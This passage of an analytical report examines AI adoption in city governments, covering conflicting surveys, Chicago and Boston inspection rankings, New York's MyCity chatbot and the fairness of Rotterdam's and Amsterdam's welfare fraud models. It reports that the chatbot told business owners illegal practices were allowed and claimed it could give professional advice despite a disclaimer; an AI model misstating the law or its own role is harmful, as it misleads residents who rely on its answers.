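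All of Japan's 47 prefectures and 1,741 municipalities answered the survey reported in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Publication of the Results of the FY2025 Survey* (2026), so missing replies do not affect its count. The ministry also counts introduction separately from trials and definite plans. Its *自治体における生成AI導入状況* (2025) shows that 90% of the designated cities (large cities with extra powers) had introduced generative AI at the end of 2024, compared with only 30% of other municipalities. Including trials and definite plans raised the figure for other municipalities to 51%.

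Of all 1,788 local governments, the narrower measure counts 573 (32%), and the broader one, which includes trials and plans, counts 946 (53%). The next edition, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *自治体における生成AI導入状況（令和７年度）* (2026), puts the broader count at 1,323 (74%) by 31 October 2025. Jiji Press' *Japan Weighing AI Agents for Understaffed Local Govts* (2026) reports, citing the ministry, that 74% of local governments "were using AI in some form" on that date. The matching percentages suggest that the article reported trials and plans as use.

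Few governments have checked each department for AI use. Will County, Illinois, did so in early 2026 and found it in eleven departments, including the health department, the circuit clerk and the sheriff's office, which used Axon's Draft One to write police reports. Most departments said that neither the county's lawyers nor its IT department had vetted their tools, and the county did not expect to have its first AI policy until that summer (Beecher Local, 2026). A survey of the IT department alone could have missed much of this use.

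### Why the answers differ

Each survey respondent sees only part of a government. An employee knows about the chatbot they use but may not know what their employer has bought. In the MissionSquare survey, 15% of employees weren't sure whether their department limited AI at all. A head of IT knows about licences and pilots but not about free accounts on personal phones. A city manager may not know the details of either and may answer based on the city's priorities.

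People also disagree about what counts as AI. In a 2024 survey by the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, 52% of respondents said their city was using AI, but 76% said it was using generative AI. Generative AI is a type of AI, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. Respondents presumably took "using AI" to mean an official system and thought of ChatGPT only when asked about generative AI. Technical labels don't help much either. The Local Government Association defined "perceptive AI" as software that recognises faces or analyses images and sound, while Esnaashari and colleagues print a definition of the same term that is about predicting missed medical appointments and staffing levels.

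A city can acquire AI without choosing to. Fenning (2026), in *AI in Local Government*, warns that vendors are adding AI to products that UK councils already use. A council that last bought planning software in 2019 might now have a text generator in that software and still answer truthfully that it has bought no AI.

Publishers also combine stages of adoption that mean very different things to residents. *AI-powered cities of the future*, by the consultancy Deloitte, found that 87% of the cities it surveyed were "planning, piloting, or actively using" generative AI. A city in this group might have a chatbot that answers thousands of questions a day or only a line in next year's budget. This also happens when others repeat a result. Csuvar, in *AI in Local Government*, cites the English surveys for the claim that nine out of ten councils "now use AI in some capacity". That is close to the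 85% among larger authorities, but the Local Government Association's figure included councils that were only exploring AI.

The lowest figure comes from a small survey. Smart Cities Dive reported that under 2% of local governments were deploying AI across departments, citing a survey by Euna Solutions, which sells software to governments. According to BriefGlance's *Euna Solutions Report Reveals Public Sector AI Adoption Lagging Despite High Interest* (2026), 58 finance and operations leaders took part and 1.6% of them, about one person, reported broad deployment. Another 16% were piloting AI and 57% were exploring it.

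The same caution applies to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps with little human direction. *Most government leaders say they outpace private sector on AI adoption* (Route Fifty, March 2026) reported that 82% of government organisations had already adopted them. The figure comes from a survey of 118 US federal, state and local government leaders, which the research firm IDC ran for Salesforce, a company that sells agents. Of those leaders, 97.5% made decisions about their agency's AI or belonged to the team that did. An agency with no AI programme would have had few such people, so the sample probably leaned towards adopters. The survey also combined three levels of government, so the 82% can't be taken as the rate for cities.

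Japan's ministry is at a much earlier stage. In July 2026 it held the first meeting of a study group on which tasks local governments could give to agents and how employees could manage those agents. The group plans to publish its final report around summer 2027. There does not yet seem to be a reliable count of agents in city governments anywhere.

### One city in three surveys

A hypothetical city has 1,000 employees, about 400 of whom use free chatbots to draft letters and tidy up meeting notes. The permit office is three months into a trial of software that sorts applications, and nobody has decided whether to keep it. The city has no AI policy and has adopted no tool for regular use.

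| Who answers | Question | Accurate answer | The city counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | Do you use AI tools in your work? | 400 of 1,000 say yes | An adopter |
| Head of IT | Is the city not using AI, piloting it or using it regularly? | Piloting | A pilot |
| City manager | Has the city formally adopted any AI tool? | No | A non-adopter |

All the respondents have answered truthfully. If a hundred cities were identical to this one, the employee survey would show that 40% of staff use AI, the IT survey that 100% of cities are piloting it, and the managers' survey that 0% have adopted it. A publisher who combined "piloting" with "using" could report 100% adoption.

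The three results also change after different events. If the permit office drops its trial next month, the head of IT will change the answer to "not using", and the next IT survey will show a fall in adoption, although the 400 employees will still be drafting letters as before. If the city then buys a licence for everyone, the manager's answer will change to yes, even if the only practical change is that the same 400 people use a different website.

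### The 96% of mayors

One widely repeated figure also describes the wrong people. The National League of Cities, an association of US cities, states in Jordan (2026), *How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI*, that "96 percent of mayors" report interest in using AI. KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, repeated the figure in *Local governments expand AI use while navigating transparency concerns*.

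In October 2023, Bloomberg Philanthropies (2023) released research it had done with the Centre for Public Impact. They had surveyed 80 mayors around the world and, separately, 53 cities. More than three quarters of the mayors were interested in generative AI, as Axios' *Mayors test out AI tools in city government* (2023) correctly reported at the time. A later article, Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Mayors are interested in generative AI, but adoption rates remain low*, reports that 78% of the 80 mayors were interested or extremely interested and that 96% of city staff were interested. The 96% figure most likely comes from the staff who answered for the 53 cities, since 51 out of 53 is 96%.

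The mix-up began close to the source. A CityLab blog post, which The Living Library's *Cities are ramping up to make the most of generative AI* reproduces, gave the figure as "mayors (96 percent)". The World Economic Forum's *Cities are sizing up the generative AI skyline* (2024) merged the two groups into "100 mayors and city staff". Jordan's American article from 2026 changed "generative AI" to "AI" and repeated the finding, which covered cities worldwide, without a date.

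Interest also did not mean use. In the same research, only one of the 53 cities (2%) was implementing generative AI, and 13% had set policies or guidelines for it. Jordan contrasts the 96% with the 10% of local governments that have assigned AI staff and the 9% that have AI policies, figures that match ICMA's results from spring 2024. The article also says that 38% of technology leaders consider their organisations unprepared, which matches a 2024 survey covered in American City & County's *Are local governments prepared for AI?*. Interest may well still exceed readiness, but these figures come from different groups surveyed in 2023 and 2024, so they can't show how large the gap is in 2026.

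### How early the early stage is

In every recent employee survey, at least one in four respondents used chatbots, too many for a city to treat this as the habit of a few enthusiasts. The extent of formal adoption is less clear. It was clearly behind individual use in the EU and US samples, but less so in the UK, and most large Japanese cities had introduced generative AI by the end of 2024. Large cities may already be past the "early" stage in terms of whether they use AI at all.

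It fits their rules better, although those are changing quickly too. By early 2025, 41% of the responding English councils were using a specific AI policy to manage risk, up 13 points from the original survey, while 49% relied on policies they already had. Having a policy doesn't mean that staff know about it. Only 8% of UK respondents on Prolific had heard of the national government's framework for generative AI, which was just over a year old, and NYSAC found that 18 counties had AI policies but only a fraction of staff had received training. Fenning writes that many UK councils in 2026 consider themselves at a relatively early stage. *Report finds uneven AI readiness across councils* (Eichler, 2026) describes a study of 208 councils in which some were advancing quickly and many others had barely begun.

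None of these counts measures how much is at stake. Among English councils using or exploring AI, 83% had adopted generative AI and 20% had adopted predictive AI, such as software that assigns an adult to a social care service. Each council counts once, whether it summarises its own minutes or predicts which families will need help. A count of governments also gives a village the same weight as New York, whose agencies report many separate tools. Fenning reviewed 101 published case studies and interviewed 35 people, and found that the most common uses were note-taking, transcription and translation, alongside many less common specialised tools. This is better evidence of what councils do with AI, but it can't be used to estimate the adoption rate, because councils seldom publish case studies about tools they abandoned or never tried.

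A better survey would build on Japan's by getting answers from every government, or from nearly all of a random sample, and counting use, trials and plans separately. But Japan's ministry sends its questions to each government's information department, so its count probably misses staff who use free accounts. Researchers would also need to collect a list of tools from every department in each sampled city, as in Will County, showing what each tool is for and who approved it. They would then survey a random selection of the city's employees anonymously, asking which AI tools they had used in the past week and whether the city had provided them.

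Comparing the list with the employees' answers would show how much AI use had any approval. In the invented city, the list would include the permit office's trial, while the answers would show that about 40% of staff used chatbots nobody had approved. The larger that share is in real cities, the less AI use a council can control through purchasing.

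## Whether early projects have delivered what was promised

The argument for early adoption depends on the tools working. City governments publish many success stories, but few include enough detail for an outsider to check them. Restaurant inspection is an exception, because Chicago released the data and code behind its model and Boston let researchers follow an experiment with its inspectors. Both projects used much simpler models than today's, but they are still useful because the main difficulties were in how the cities measured success and whether staff followed the rankings, rather than in the models themselves.

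### Chicago's seven days

Chicago has more than 15,000 food establishments and about three dozen inspectors. Roughly 15% of routine inspections find a critical violation, an immediate health hazard such as food kept at an unsafe temperature. In 2014 the city's analysts built a model to predict which inspections would find one, so that inspectors could visit those restaurants first. Inspectors would make as many visits as before, but the city hoped they would find critical violations sooner, so that fewer people would be exposed to them.

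The analysts used logistic regression, which weights each feature of a case, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. They trained the model on 17,075 inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. Its 16 features included past violations, the time since the last inspection, the day's temperature, nearby burglaries and which of six groups the restaurant's inspector belonged to.

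The City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* describes a test of ranking food inspections by predicted risk. In September and October 2014, inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in their usual order and found critical violations at 258 of them, 141 (55%) in the first half of the period. Analysts later ranked the same inspections from highest risk to lowest and worked out when inspectors would have found each violation in that order. They would have found 178 (69%) in the first half, and violations would have been found about seven and a half days earlier on average.

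This was a simulation, which the city calls a "retrodiction", and no inspector followed the model's order during the test. But on the same page, the city states that establishments with violations "were discovered over one week earlier", and the Harvard publication Data-Smart City Solutions also reported the seven days as something Chicago had achieved.

Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) examined the released data in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* and gave several reasons to doubt the result. The average gain of 7.4 days had a standard deviation of 25 days, so the new order would have reached some violations later than the inspectors did. The simulation also assumed that a violation found on one day would have been there on any other day in the two months. That assumption is questionable for food temperature, the most common critical violation, because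 temperature-related violations were more frequent in summer.

The inspector groups are a more serious problem. The strictest group reported critical violations in 41% of its inspections and the most lenient in 2%. In the model, a link to the strictest group multiplied a restaurant's odds of a violation by 4.7, while a critical violation at the last inspection multiplied them by 1.5. A restaurant with a clean record and a strict inspector could therefore rank above one with a recent critical violation and a lenient inspector. In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021) compared restaurants that more than one group had visited and confirmed that the difference came from the inspectors rather than the restaurants.

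Linking restaurants to inspectors probably inflated the seven-day gain. The model put all 99 restaurants linked to the strictest group of inspectors among the first 234 visits, or roughly the first nine days of the two months. Kannan and colleagues took the linked inspector to be the one from the previous visit, but Singh and colleagues, like the city, describe the inspector as the one making the current visit. If the latter is right, the strictest inspectors could hardly have kept to the simulated schedule, which squeezed two months of their work into nine days. Part of the gain would then have come from sending strict inspectors out first rather than from finding dirtier kitchens.

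Using the model would also have favoured some neighbourhoods, because each inspector covers only part of the city. When Singh and colleagues repeated the simulation over sixteen 60-day periods, inspectors found violations sooner than the citywide average in four of Chicago's nine regions, and at least ten days later than average in two others. Differences by race and income were small. Reordering each inspector's own list, instead of the whole city's, balanced speed and fairness better than retraining the model did, and would also have kept each inspector's workload realistic.

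In January 2015, Chicago began using a model that predicts food code violations to decide which restaurants to inspect first. If it worked, routine inspections should have found violations more often and inspections prompted by complaints less often, since inspectors would already have dealt with the worst kitchens. Kannan and colleagues found that both kinds of inspection found violations more often. City staff told them that changes made after feedback from the state health department could explain the increase. The city kept no restaurants on the old schedule for comparison, so nobody could separate the model's effect from other changes. In July 2018, a new food code replaced the categories of violation that the model was trained to predict.

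Chicago deserves credit for publishing enough for others to find these faults, and researchers still build on its work. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, a 2026 paper, cites both the city's account and the critique. But the evidence supports a much smaller claim than the city made, which is that the model put past inspections in a better order than the usual one. It is unknown whether the model ever got an inspector to a dangerous kitchen sooner.

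### When inspectors could ignore the ranking

Boston tested its rankings with inspectors on the job, and *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The figures here come from the team's 2022 draft of the same title (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues). That draft does not name the city, but an earlier version, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), identifies it as Boston.

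In February and March 2016, the head inspector asked each inspector to rank the restaurants in their ward in the order they intended to visit them. The city's data team produced two other rankings. One sorted restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other used a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, trained on past violations and Yelp data, including reviews. The random forest came from a public contest that more than 700 people signed up for.

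Every two weeks, inspectors received a list that mixed the top choices from all three rankings in random order, with instructions to work down it. The department told them that the data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but not that an algorithm had picked them. The researchers then scored the violations, giving one point for a minor fault, two for a critical one and five for a direct risk of food-borne illness.

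| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants ranked | Inspected | Average points when inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 171 (58%) | 6.8 |
| Past violations only | 97 | 28 (29%) | 11.7 |
| Past violations and Yelp only | 108 | 29 (27%) | 11.8 |
| More than one ranking | 176 | 52 (30%) | 14.5 |

Restaurants picked only by an algorithm scored about 70% higher than those picked only by an inspector. The simple average, which a city could calculate in a spreadsheet, did as well as the random forest, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference of about four points either way.

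But inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own. If they had visited the first three groups in the table at the same rate, the same 228 visits would have found violations worth roughly 10% more points, assuming that the restaurants they skipped resembled the ones they visited. That assumption may be wrong, because the estimates for the two algorithms rest on 57 restaurants that the inspectors chose themselves. They do not seem to have picked those nearest the top of the algorithms' rankings, but the skipped restaurants could still have been cleaner.

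Inspectors also had to skip many restaurants, because the lists contained 1,042 and they had time for only 361. Afterwards, they most often explained their choices by distance, but Glaeser and colleagues found that they had often passed over an algorithm's choice that was closer than the restaurant they went to next. Inspectors were also not significantly better at reaching overdue restaurants, serious violations or popular places. They did favour older businesses, which may reflect a rule of thumb about where trouble is likely. The points don't cover the department's other aims, such as deterring violations, so the inspectors may have been doing something useful that the researchers did not measure.

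The rankings have the same weakness as Chicago's, because past violations partly reflect who did the inspecting. This probably mattered less in Boston, which ranked restaurants within each ward, because restaurants in the same ward have mostly had the same inspectors. The 2019 version also reports that both algorithms were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, an effect a city might not want.

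Boston kept exploring targeting for a few years, then dropped it and went back to scheduling inspections based on required visits and complaints. By the time of the draft, the researchers had also interviewed 29 other inspection departments. Seven used data to guide inspections, and those that had tried more sophisticated models had replaced them with simpler ones. All 29 let inspectors make the final choice. In one department, 14 of the 36 inspectors never used the recommendations and only four used them weekly.

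Staff vary in how much they respond to a model. The child welfare caseworkers Wildeman studied seldom changed a decision because of a risk score, but Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that an algorithm's recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 50%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant commits a violent crime. An inspector who skips a restaurant may have less to fear from a mistake, and so less reason to follow the list.

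A city that buys a ranking must therefore decide how freely staff may depart from it. If Chicago's inspectors had been required to follow its rankings, the distortions in them would have directly affected their daily work, but optional rankings may change very little. Government Technology's *Analytics with a Side of Discretion* recommends "documented exceptions" in health inspections. If inspectors had to note why they skipped a restaurant, the department could compare their reasons with the findings of a later visit and learn when their judgment was more accurate than the model's predictions.

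### New York's business chatbot

A chatbot that answers questions gives staff no ranking to override, and often no employee checks its answers before residents see them. In October 2023, New York City announced the MyCity chatbot, which it described as a pilot, and promised business owners easier access to "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" (New York City, 2023).

In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's AI chatbot. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the chatbot told them employers could take a share of workers' tips, businesses could refuse cash and landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. New York law forbids all three, with rare exceptions for vouchers. Offenhartz's *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024) reports that the chatbot also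 suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten.

Reporters and readers chose these questions, so the answers show that serious errors occurred but not how often. The answers also varied. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent when a landlord failed to make repairs, and the chatbot flatly said no. Reporters then entered the same words twice and got two very different replies. A correct answer during a test therefore did not guarantee that the next person would get it too.

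Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and defended it, saying that letting users find the faults was "how it's done" and that the city would fix them. The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, but the chatbot still answered yes when a reporter asked whether it could give professional business advice. The warning also removed much of the chatbot's benefit, because business owners who have to check every answer against the city's website could consult the website instead.

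The city improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and named it as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and its running cost was unclear, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the news coverage and suggested the cut. By 4 February the chatbot was gone, with a notice on its page that the "beta test has ended".

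The city learned from this pilot largely because journalists tested the chatbot. Shortly before their first report, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, told a panel that the chatbot had "garnered trust". In the remarks that The Markup reported, neither Kim nor Adams said how many of its answers were right. Without an accuracy figure and a target to compare it with, the city could not prove that the chatbot was improving or say when it had failed. The pilot ran for more than two years and ended when a new mayor needed savings.

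Los Angeles was more cautious at the time. Its chatbots drew on content that staff had closely curated and did not use large language models, the technology behind generative chatbots. This limits what residents can ask but lets staff read every possible answer in advance.

Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and a current one would probably get many of the reporters' questions right. New York now has an AI search in its 311 app. Donnelly (2026), in *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, describes searching for "sewer backup" after a foul smell filled the building one night and not getting the right answer. One search can't settle whether the new tool is good. The city could find out by having 311 staff judge whether each of a few hundred real searches led to the right form.

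### Minutes saved in the office

Most current use is in office work, where an employee usually sees a poor draft before a resident does. Fenning found a lack of robust quantitative evidence on what AI has done for UK councils. The available evidence suggests that AI saves substantial time in note-taking and transcription, because the output is typically "good enough" and easy for staff to review. Feedback from residents who encounter these tools is usually positive.

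Councils find it harder to turn this time into money. Fenning found that they saved cash only when they could easily cut an outside cost, such as a translation contract. Fenning found no evidence of an effect on the number of council jobs, and only a limited suggestion that future hiring might slow. Fenning also cites a 2024 Tony Blair Institute estimate that the UK public sector could save £41 billion, but those savings would come from employing fewer people, so a council with no plans to cut staff can't count on a share of them.

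Suppose 50 social workers each save two hours a week on case notes. A case study could report this as "100 hours saved" however they use the time. The total is nearly the working time of three full-time employees, but the council's wage bill stays the same. Families benefit if the social workers spend the time on extra visits, but if it goes into answering email, the council may have bought software that brings little residents would notice.

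Most claims about time savings also come from the people using the tools. In the ten-country survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, which put the question only to people who had used AI, 79% said it had improved their productivity. This is good evidence that they like the tools, but nobody timed their work. Only 29% said AI had increased what their employers expected of them, which Esnaashari and colleagues take as a reason to doubt how transformative it has been so far. Users may have put the saved time into better work or a less hectic day, both of which have value, or they may have saved less time than they thought.

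People can easily misjudge how much time a chatbot saves them because they notice the drafting more than the checking. A letter might take an officer 20 minutes to write. With a chatbot, the draft takes 8 minutes, and the officer reports a saving of 12. But the officer spends another 7 minutes checking the facts, and a manager spends 5 correcting the tone, so the letter still takes 20 minutes of staff time. With a standard letter that needs only a glance, nearly all of the 12 minutes would be saved. A survey can't distinguish between these cases, and the net saving probably varies from task to task.

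Earlier digital reforms also give reason for caution. Esnaashari and colleagues note that UK public services went through one digital reform programme after another from 1997 to 2019, yet their productivity rose by only 0.2% a year. Generative AI may do better, partly because staff can start using it without waiting for a large IT project. But the earlier programmes also promised efficiency, and productivity grew slowly even though many of the individual tools presumably saved people time.

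### What a convincing trial would look like

Many published claims about city AI lack a baseline, a record of how the work went before the city adopted the tool. A council that never measured how long its case notes took can only rely on staff's memory. Other claims have a baseline but no comparison group, as with Chicago's model once it was in use. Failures also tend to go unreported, and Amsterdam is unusual in having published the disappointing results of its welfare pilot.

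Cities can fix these problems with ordinary methods. A city testing transcription software for social workers, for example, could first spend two months recording how long they take to complete their notes, using case-system logs and short work diaries. It would then draw lots to decide which teams get the software first. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning individuals because colleagues share tips and sometimes logins. If the software worked, the other teams would get it six months later.

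A trial also needs enough records. A common rule of thumb is about 16 × (s/d)² per group, where s is the standard deviation of the times and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If completion times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes and the city wants to detect a saving of 10 minutes, each group needs 16 × 4², or 256 records. In practice it would need more, because notes by the same person or team tend to be similar. A trial with a dozen enthusiasts and no comparison group can show whether the software crashes, but it can't reliably detect a saving of this size.

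To judge whether the software had delivered, the city would need to check the accuracy of its case notes as well as its speed. In Flint, Michigan, crews could check a model's prediction of a water pipe's material by digging up the pipe, but case notes have no such simple check. The city could ask experienced social workers to compare a sample of notes with the original recordings, without telling them which notes the software wrote, and count serious errors such as a wrong name or a missing allegation. It would also track how the time saved was used, for example by counting visits and measuring how long families wait for one.

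Cities that use ranking models should also send inspectors to some restaurants at random, whatever their score, because otherwise they never learn about the places that both the model and the staff ignore. In Boston, a random sample of the skipped restaurants would have resolved the main remaining doubt about the algorithms' advantage. Cities should also consider how many restaurants a model flags, because it can raise its hit rate simply by flagging fewer. Between November 2016 and March 2017, Chicago tried a system that flagged restaurants from Google users' searches and locations. According to Kannan and colleagues, 52% of the system's inspections found violations, compared with 23% of routine ones, but it covered only 132 restaurants, while inspectors made 9,495 routine visits.

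To test a chatbot, city lawyers could write correct answers to several hundred real questions from residents, and staff could ask the chatbot each question several times before launch and again whenever the vendor changes the model. Asking the city's phone line the same questions would provide a fair comparison, since human staff also make mistakes.

Before these trials begin, the city should publish what it will measure and what result would make it stop. This takes little paperwork and makes it harder for a mayor to keep a failing tool or for a vendor to pick the best number afterwards. The trials also take staff time that small governments may not have. Fenning recommends outside funding for high-quality evaluations. This would suit common tools such as transcription, because many councils have the same question about them and few could afford to answer it alone.

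## Whether risk scores place their errors on disadvantaged residents

A model can outperform staff overall and still make most of its mistakes about one group of residents. In restaurant inspection, a mistake means an unnecessary visit for the owner, but in welfare, officials may search the home of someone who has done nothing wrong or delay a payment that person depends on. The evidence on whom such errors affect is unusually detailed for Rotterdam and Amsterdam, because both cities gave journalists their models. Rotterdam stopped using its model in 2021 and Amsterdam in 2023, so neither represents current technology, but fairness is hard to measure for any score that a city gives to people.

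Dutch municipalities pay social assistance and check who qualifies for it. For two decades, more than a hundred of them used crude software to score recipients' fraud risk, according to *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The national government's pursuit of childcare benefit fraud did far more damage. It wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the cabinet resigned in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

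### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model, which the consultancy Accenture helped build, to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published a reconstruction of the model in 2023. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain how they ran the model on the city's training data, which officials had accidentally left in the source code of a file.

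The model combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person. It calculated a score between 0 and 1 from 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. The city ranked all recipients and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores each year. Some only had to send documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

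Kersing (2026), in *The Digital Welfare State*, quotes Mrs Ceylan, a welfare recipient who told a Rotterdam council committee in December 2021 about three employees storming into a home and turning everything upside down. She also wanted to see all the data the city held about her. Her testimony does not establish that the model had selected anyone for such a visit. She could hardly have found out, since government-backed auditors had concluded that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to WIRED's article on the Pulitzer Center site.

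The training data came from past investigations, which the city labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label covered a wide range of breaches, because recipients must report any change in their finances or living situation. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample. The city had found many of the people in the training data through anonymous tips or themed investigations, which could target, for example, all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. If officials look harder at one group, they find more breaches there, and a model trained on the results gives that group higher risk scores. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative dataset of the same size. Yet age affected the score more than any other input, and younger people scored higher.

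The model was also inaccurate. According to internal documents, it was 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means checks on the people it selected found a breach 50% more often, they found one about 32% of the time, and about two in three of those people had broken no rule.

Braun and colleagues tested for bias by comparing real groups, such as parents and non-parents. They also changed one characteristic for everyone in copies of the data and compared the scores, which isolates that characteristic's effect. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among the high scorers as in the data overall. When the researchers varied only parenthood, the factor for a parent of one child was 1.09, so most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tend to share.

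Language had a larger effect. When everyone's record listed poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when it listed good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. The model also flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. When the researchers gave everyone the profile of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone the profile of a single Dutch man.

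These tests measured which groups received high risk scores, but not how often people in those groups were wrongly flagged. The researchers did not have the fraud labels, so they could not check whether the groups with high scores had also broken the rules more often. If young mothers were no more likely than others to break a rule, flagging them more often would probably have meant wrongly investigating more of them. The tests do establish that gender or language alone could raise a person's score, which is a serious objection even without the error rates.

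Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that using low literacy as an input to the city's risk-scoring model risked discrimination by proxy. The city changed the model's inputs four times, concluded that it could never entirely free the model from bias, and stopped using it that year. It told Braun and colleagues that its own assessments had found bias, but confirmed that it had never run a script in its code to check whether the model over-selected certain groups. The city suspended the model two years before the 2023 investigation that the Pulitzer Center article credits with forcing the suspension.

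### Why the measures of fairness conflict

A high score is unfair only in some senses, which is why the error rates missing in Rotterdam matter. Suppose a city scores two groups of 1,000 claimants, and in each group 100 people have a real problem with their claim and 900 have done nothing wrong. If the model's false positive rate is 4% in group A and 8% in group B, the city wrongly sends investigators to 36 people in A and 72 in B.

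Suppose it also finds 70 of the 100 real problems in each group. It then flags 106 people in A and 142 in B. The share of flagged people who have done nothing wrong, called the false discovery rate, is 34% in A and 51% in B. Group B therefore has both a higher false positive rate and a higher false discovery rate, and lowering its false positive rate to 4% would make the groups equal on both.

This is no longer possible if the base rates differ. Suppose 200 people in group B have a real problem, and the model still finds 70% of the problems in each group.

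| | Group A | Group B, same false positive rate as A | Group B, same false discovery rate as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a real problem | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 70 | 140 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 36 | 32 | 72 |
| False positive rate | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| False discovery rate | 34% | 19% | 34% |
| Share of the group flagged | 10.6% | 17.2% | 21.2% |

If the city equalises the false positive rate, flags are less reliable in A, where 34% are wrong, than in B, where 19% are. If it makes flags equally reliable in both groups, an honest person in B is more than twice as likely as one in A to be investigated. The city could equalise both the false positive rate and the reliability of flags by finding only about 62 of B's 200 problems, but it would then miss 69% of the problems in B, compared with 30% in A.

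The conflict follows from a short formula. Let *p* be the base rate, *t* the share of real problems that the model finds, and *w* the false discovery rate. Then:

false positive rate = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × *w*/(1 − *w*)

If two groups have the same *t* and *w* but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are a model that never flags anyone wrongly and one that finds no problems.

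A poor model can often become fairer by several measures at once before those measures conflict. If the false positive rate in group B were 12%, lowering it to 9% would narrow the gaps in both measures. Below 9%, the city would have to choose between them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* therefore overstates the conflict when it says that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

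### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Officials wanted to investigate fewer welfare applications and find problems in a larger share of those they investigated. They projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Preventing debt was part of the aim, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), because people who receive too much have to pay it back.

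Smart Check scored new applications using 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

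The city presented its plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The council objected to inputs such as year of birth, and the developers removed several. In March 2022 the council still advised the city to stop, because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and it considered this use of personal data disproportionate. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, and the city went ahead with its plan to test the model on applicants. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to begin.

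Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
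| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants were worse off on the last. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones had applications worth investigating. Because these shares differ, the conflict between measures applied here. Both shares are far higher than the roughly 7% of welfare recipients whom caseworkers normally flagged.

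Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials reasoned that an unnecessary investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should carry the same burden. By this measure, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at nearly twice the rate of those with a Western one, and men at a rate 14% higher than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' choices, which few governments do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

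The developers corrected the model by giving more weight, when training it, to Western applicants with problem applications and non-Western applicants without them, and less weight to the opposite cases. This weakened the link between nationality and problems in the training data. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports later found that the correction had made the model wrongly flag full-time parents even more often relative to other applicants, a gap the city had not examined.

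### What the live pilot showed

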